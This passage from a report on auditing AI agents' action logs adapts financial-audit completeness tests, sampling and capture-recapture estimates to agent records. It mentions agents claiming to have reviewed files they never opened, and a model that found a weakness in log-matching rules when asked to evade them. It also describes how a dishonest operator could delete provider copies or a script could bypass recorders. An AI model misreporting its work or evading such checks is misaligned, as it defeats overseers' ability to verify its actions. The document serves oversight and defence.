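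Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying a harness to replace a failing test's output with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. This happened in 11 of 14 runs, since the other three had no failing result to replace. The model side of the ledger contained the false output, but the environment side had logged the test's exit code, a number returned when a program ends that shows whether it failed. A check of exit codes flagged all 11 runs and none of 14 normal ones.

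The environment-side record alone would also have been incomplete, because SWE-agent's refused calls never started a process. Only the model-side record could show that the model had issued them.

An outside record that repeats a false statement can also make the statement more convincing. In two of the modified runs, the agent failed to fix the fault. Sonnet 5 correctly judged both faults unfixed from the harness's record, but judged both fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest an auditor should check exit codes mechanically rather than rely on a model to notice them.

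### Who checks the operator?

The operator runs both the agent and the ledger, and Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. Their database lets the recording programs add entries but not change or delete them, though the database's owner can remove that restriction. A public service timestamps the latest hash, but like any outside checkpoint, this can expose only changes made after the timestamp.

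The model provider may have a copy of the model calls that the operator can't edit. The researchers retrieved OpenAI's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and both checks gave the same results with either source. This shows that the comparison is practical, but not whether it would catch a dishonest operator, because nobody had falsified the ledger.

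A dishonest operator who holds the account's access key could avoid creating a copy of a call or delete it afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, users can retrieve a call only if they made it with storage turned on. OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* describes how to remove a stored call.

But a missing copy doesn't prove misconduct. When Dai and colleagues added two more harnesses, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls (73%). This may be because both harnesses received replies in a continuous stream, unlike the first three.

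The researchers also looked up each copy by its identifier. If an operator deleted a call and its identifier from the ledger, an auditor working from the ledger wouldn't know which identifier to look up. The auditor would need the provider's full list of calls for every account the agent could have used. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the logging proxy, and no other connection succeeded, but the operator also controls that restriction.

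Even a full set of copies covers only the conversation with the model. The provider has no record of the processes and files on the operator's machine, so its copies couldn't reveal a changed exit code. If an AI company runs agents on its own models, its copies aren't independent of the operator. An outsider would then have to keep the ledger or receive its entries as they are written. Dai and colleagues accept that if no copy exists outside the operator's control, the ledger is only a consistency check.

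## How do financial auditors look for unrecorded items, and does the method carry over?

Financial auditors face much the same problem as someone checking an agent's log, because the company they audit keeps its own books. A company that leaves out a debt looks healthier than it is, and the books may contain no sign of the missing entry. Auditors have standard procedures for finding such omissions, and most have a counterpart for agents.

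### What auditors mean by completeness

When managers publish accounts, they implicitly claim that the contents are right in several respects. Auditors call these claims assertions. The main international list is in ISA 315, one of the International Standards on Auditing. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, publishes its own edition, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2025) includes these three:

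- occurrence: the transactions and events in the books happened, and they pertain to the company
- completeness: every transaction and event that should be in the books is there
- cutoff: each one is in the correct accounting period.

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its *AS 1105* defines occurrence and completeness in nearly the same way.

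The occurrence test in ISA 315 also requires a recorded event to belong to the company, which is easy to forget when checking an agent's log. In Zhao's case of the March emails, a person rather than the agent may have sent the fourth email. If someone added that email to the agent's log to complete the log, the entry might fail the test.

Auditors need separate evidence for each assertion, since showing that the recorded debts are real doesn't rule out unrecorded ones. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires direct tests of every relevant assertion for each significant account, however good the company's own safeguards seem.

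In August, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), proposed new versions of its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. Comments are due by 15 December. ISA 315, which contains the assertions, isn't one of the three.

### Which end to start from

To look for unrecorded items, an auditor starts from evidence outside the books and checks that each event has an entry. This is a test of completeness. A test of occurrence runs the other way, from an entry in the books to evidence that the event happened. In an example from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, an auditor testing the completeness of sales picks customer orders and traces them forward to the sales account. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries from the sales account and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders.

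The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) describes the starting point for completeness more broadly, as items the auditor expects the accounts to include.

In the agent log with 190 entries for 200 actions, the direction of the check determines which errors it finds. Checking every entry against outside evidence would reveal the four false entries but none of the 14 omissions. To find the omissions, an auditor could start from a full outside list of the 200 actions and look for each one in the log, though this would miss the false entries.

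Auditors can't find unrecorded items by testing more of the recorded ones. In its notes on reviews of auditors' work, ACCA lists the mistake of checking recorded debts against invoices, which some auditors do when they should be looking for unrecorded debts. The equivalent mistake with an agent would be to take 100 log entries, confirm each one with the service concerned, and conclude that the log is complete.

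The more important direction to check depends on who would gain from an error. A company that wants to look profitable might invent sales or leave out debts. An operator who wants an agent to look reliable might gain from invented test passes and unlogged policy violations. An auditor could therefore start from the log to look for invented test passes, and from outside records to look for missing emails and payments.

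### Five procedures and their counterparts

| Audit procedure | Counterpart for an agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look for gaps in prenumbered documents | Look for gaps in sequence numbers | Actions that never got a number |
| Test the cutoff between periods | Match actions on both sides of the period's start and end | Effects that come long after the period |
| Search for unrecorded liabilities | Look for later effects that no entry explains | Actions that leave nothing behind |
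| Ask third parties for confirmation | Get each service's own list of the agent's requests | Services that nobody thought to ask |
| Check reports that the company produced | Check how the operator exported the log | Gaps in the original log |

Many companies number their invoices, cheques and dispatch notes in advance. An auditor looks for missing numbers and asks to see cancelled documents, since a clerk could use one and then claim to have cancelled it. Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries in an agent's log in the same way. Refused and abandoned calls are like cancelled documents, so they should keep their numbers and entries. In both settings, the method misses anything that was never given a number, such as goods that leave a warehouse without a dispatch note or calls that bypass the gateway.

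ACCA describes a cutoff test in which the auditor notes the last dispatch and goods-received documents during the stock count. The auditor then traces them to invoices to check that the sales and purchases are recorded in the right year.

Suppose an investigator is checking an agent's emails for March. The agent sends one at 23:59:58 on 31 March, and the mail server records its delivery four seconds later, on 1 April. If the investigator compares only the March records, the log entry has no matching delivery and looks fabricated. Conversely, an email sent in the last seconds of February and delivered in March could seem to be missing from the log. The investigator can avoid both errors by matching records from a few extra days at each end of the month, then deciding which emails belong to March. Anyone claiming that the March log is complete should specify whether emails are dated by when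 they were sent or when they were delivered.

### Looking for what turns up later

An unpaid supplier usually asks for the money eventually, so a debt missing from the books in December may well be found in January. ACCA recommends reviewing payments and purchase invoices dated after the end of the period. If a payment or invoice is for goods that arrived before the period ended, the auditor checks that the debt was in the accounts. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill calls this a search for unrecorded liabilities and treats it as a major test of completeness.

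An investigator can also wait for effects that no log entry explains, such as a bounced email or a bill for a cloud server that nobody remembers starting. The investigator can also compare the agent's files, accounts and scheduled jobs before and after a session. A log entry should account for each difference.

This method can reveal an action that bypassed every recorder, as long as the action left something behind. It could miss an agent reading a confidential file, because reading a file may change nothing.

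Auditors also look for items recorded in the wrong account. ACCA suggests reviewing the repairs account for purchases that should be listed as assets. Similarly, a list of uploads drawn from an agent's log would omit any upload logged only as a shell command.

### Asking an outsider

The PCAOB's *AS 2310* covers confirmation, in which an auditor asks a bank, customer or supplier about its dealings with the company. The auditor chooses the items and exchanges requests and replies directly with the other party, so the company has little chance to alter them. The standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The IAASB is revising the international equivalent and discussed a first full draft in September, according to its project page (IAASB, 2026).

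The form of the request affects how good the evidence is. An auditor can state a balance and ask the other party whether it is right, or leave the balance blank for them to fill in. According to the PCAOB, blank forms may provide more reliable evidence but might get fewer replies. A request that needs an answer only if the figure is wrong provides much less evidence, because silence could mean that nobody read the request.

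The auditor should therefore ask the mail provider for every email with an attachment that the agent's account sent externally in March. Asking whether the provider delivered the three emails in the log would test only occurrence.

The auditor also has to decide which services to ask, and a list taken from the log will omit any service whose use was never logged. The PCAOB recommends that financial auditors consider asking banks about other dealings with the company, such as credit lines and guarantees. An auditor of an agent's log could similarly ask a service to list every account and access key that belongs to the agent's operator.

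For cash and money owed by customers, auditors may read an outside party's records directly instead of sending a request. This could be the easiest way to audit agents, since many online services keep searchable records. But the auditor would need access that the operator can't restrict or filter. The PCAOB similarly bars auditors from using an intermediary for confirmations if the company could override the intermediary's safeguards.

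When nobody replies, the auditor normally looks for other evidence. The PCAOB allows auditors to skip this step if treating every unanswered item as entirely wrong wouldn't change the audit's outcome. An investigator could apply the same test to an operator's claim of, say, 99% coverage. If a service doesn't respond, the investigator can count all the agent's known requests to it as unlogged and see whether coverage is still at least 99%.

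### Checking the lists themselves

Auditors often work from reports the company produced, such as a list of the quarter's sales. Under AS 1105, they should test whether such a report is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls meant to ensure this. Completeness matters because a sample drawn from the list can't include items missing from it.

An exported agent log is this kind of report. The query that produced it might use the wrong time zone, leave out low-level messages or stop at 10,000 rows. An auditor can read the query, rerun it on the original data and check that known actions appear in the result.

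The PCAOB has a separate rule for electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to the auditor. The auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor should also test whether the company changed it, or test the safeguards against changes. Copies of model calls that an operator downloaded from the model's provider would need the same checks. It would be simpler for the auditor to get the copies directly from the provider, and they would normally be more reliable evidence.

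Auditors also question staff, but the PCAOB doesn't accept the answers alone as sufficient evidence. Asking an agent whether it logged everything is probably even less reliable, because agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened.

### Testing the recorder as well as its entries

Auditors call a safeguard that prevents or catches errors a "control", such as a warehouse system that releases goods only after creating an invoice. The FRC gives the example of revenue, where testing controls may be the best response to the risk of missing items, while testing individual transactions may be better for finding false ones. This is probably because a missing sale, unlike a false one, has no entry to examine.

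Controls are particularly important when records exist only in electronic form. The PCAOB warns that it might be impossible to get enough evidence from transactions alone in such cases. The quality of the evidence usually depends on the controls that keep the records accurate and complete. For an agent, these controls include the recorder and the restrictions that force actions to pass through it. An auditor can test them by trying to bypass or interrupt the recorder.

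A comparison of records that finds no discrepancies can't replace these tests. Both the PCAOB and the FRC state that an absence of detected errors isn't evidence that a control works. An agent's log might match the outside records in March only because the agent had no reason to use an unrecorded route that month.

A control also has to work throughout the period in question. The FRC notes that an automated control should keep working in the same way until someone changes the software. Auditors can rely on tests from earlier years if the control hasn't changed and doesn't address a significant risk, but they have to repeat the tests at least every third audit.

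This schedule would be far too slow for most agents, because their harnesses, tools and settings can change every week. For example, a successful test of OpenAI's audit log in October 2025 would not have revealed the setting that was missing after November's changes. An auditor would need a list of every configuration used during the period, and would need to test again whenever a change could have affected the recorder or the routes to it.

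### How much can a sample show?

Suppose outside records list 10,000 effects of an agent's actions. An auditor picks 300 at random and finds a log entry for all of them. If the log omits a share *p* of the effects, the chance of getting such a clean sample is approximately:

**chance of finding no omissions = (1 − p)³⁰⁰**

If the omission rate were 1%, the chance of a clean sample would be 4.9%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the omission rate is about 1%. When a sample is clean, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this bound.

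An omission rate of 1% would still mean 100 missing entries. If only five are missing, each has a 97% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all five are outside it is about 0.97⁵, or 86%, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 14%.

| Missing entries among 10,000 effects | Chance that a sample of 300 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
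| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 20 | 46% | About 1,400 |
| 5 | 14% | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

These figures assume that the auditor samples at random from the whole period. A sample of 300 effects from Tuesday would give no information about an outage on Wednesday. Auditors may also pick specific items, such as every payment above $10,000. This can be a sensible way to cover the biggest risks, but the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to project the results to the remaining items.

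If one of the 300 sampled effects has no log entry, the upper bound on the share of unlogged effects rises to about 1.6%. The operator could still be right that the log covers at least 98% of effects, but can't be right that it covers every effect unless the auditor made a matching error.

Checking every item is better when software can do the matching. AS 1105 gives an automated procedure as one example of when auditors might do this. In June 2024, the PCAOB (2024) amended AS 1105 and AS 2301 to address technology-assisted analysis of electronic information.

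Agent records are well suited to full matching, especially if both records contain the same identifiers. People then investigate only the exceptions. If 1% of 10,000 honest actions fail to match because of retries or format differences, that leaves 100 to investigate. Sampling is still useful when a person has to judge each match, for example to decide whether a shell command explains a change to a file.

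### Estimating what neither record contains

Matching every entry in the two records can't reveal an action missing from both. But if the records are independent, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many actions both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Suppose an agent sends requests to a service through a gateway. The gateway's log holds 480 actions, the service's log holds 450, and 432 are in both:

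| | In the service's log | Not in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the gateway's log | 432 | 48 |
| Not in the gateway's log | 18 | Unknown |

The gateway recorded 432 of the 450 actions in the service's log, or 96%. If it also recorded 96% of all actions, then its 480 entries are 96% of the total:

**estimated total = 480 × 450 ÷ 432 = 500**

The two logs contain 498 different actions between them, so about two more are in neither. Chance alone would typically make this estimate wrong by one or two actions.

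The 18 actions that appear only in the service's log already show that the gateway did not record everything. The estimate is more useful for judging how many others it might have missed.

It assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other log. This is often untrue for agents. A script that uploads a file to an unknown server bypasses both the gateway and the service, so neither log records it. An overloaded machine could also cause two recorders to lose entries at the same time.

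If the odds that the service misses an action were ten times as high when the gateway also misses it as when the gateway records it, the same three counts would imply 20 actions in neither log, not two. In a more extreme case, a background job could take another 100 actions that neither recorder can capture. The counts would still be 480, 450 and 432, and the estimate would still be 500, but the true total would be about 600.

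The two logs can't reveal this problem by themselves. A third record might, but an action could be missing from that one too. Making a separate estimate for each type of action also helps, because a combined estimate will be too low if payments nearly always reach both logs and file uploads often reach neither.

Matching errors usually have the opposite effect. If retries prevented eight genuine pairs from matching, the estimated total would rise from 500 to 509. The method is therefore reasonable for accidental losses, provided that losses in one log are unrelated to losses in the other and entries can be matched reliably. It works poorly for deliberate concealment, because someone hiding an action would try to keep it out of both logs.

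### What carries over to agents?

Companies enter each transaction in at least two accounts, so recording only one side puts the books out of balance. Agent logs have no such check, but this is only a limited disadvantage, because the books still balance when a transaction is missing from every account. Auditors usually need evidence from outside the books, such as a bank statement or a stock count, to find such a transaction.

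A more serious problem is that an agent's actions often have no counterparty. A supplier keeps its own accounts and wants the company to pay, but when an agent deletes a local file, no outside organisation has a record of it. A server that receives stolen data may have a record, but its owner has little reason to share it. For local actions, the operating system's record has to serve as the outside evidence, and the agent's operator often controls that record too.

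Financial audits also tolerate small errors. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes an auditor's duty as obtaining reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. "Material" roughly means large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A missing $40 invoice is rarely material to a large company, but a single command missing from an AI agent's log could be one that deleted a database.

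Zhao leaves materiality, sampling and auditor independence aside. An operator could address materiality by stating what omission rate is acceptable for each type of action.

Agents may also change their behaviour in response to checks. Auditors have a similar problem with people. AS 1105 acknowledges that observing a procedure can affect how staff carry it out, and AS 2301 calls for some unpredictability, such as unannounced tests, varied timing and checks on small items that auditors would usually ignore.

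Dai and colleagues gave a model their matching rules and asked it to evade them, and it found a weakness they had to fix. This doesn't show that agents would evade checks without being asked, but an auditor should still vary the checks and keep the details where the agent can't read them. One evasion method could also spread widely, since thousands of sessions may run on the same model.

Agents are easier to audit than companies in some ways. Software can often match all of an agent's records, and an auditor can run scripted tests on the agent. Having a company carry out a year of test transactions would be much harder.

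Reasonable assurance is a lower standard than Zhao's "supported" verdict, which has to be correct in every scenario that fits the records. An auditor can therefore give a favourable opinion even if an omission is still possible. If the evidence is insufficient, the FRC requires the auditor either to qualify the opinion by stating an exception or to give no opinion. A qualified opinion on an agent's log might be that the log is complete for external emails in March, except for one hour when the gateway's records were lost.

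It is hard to know how much confidence such an opinion would deserve. Zhao has proposed a test but has not run it. Researchers would plant known violations, remove some of the records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.
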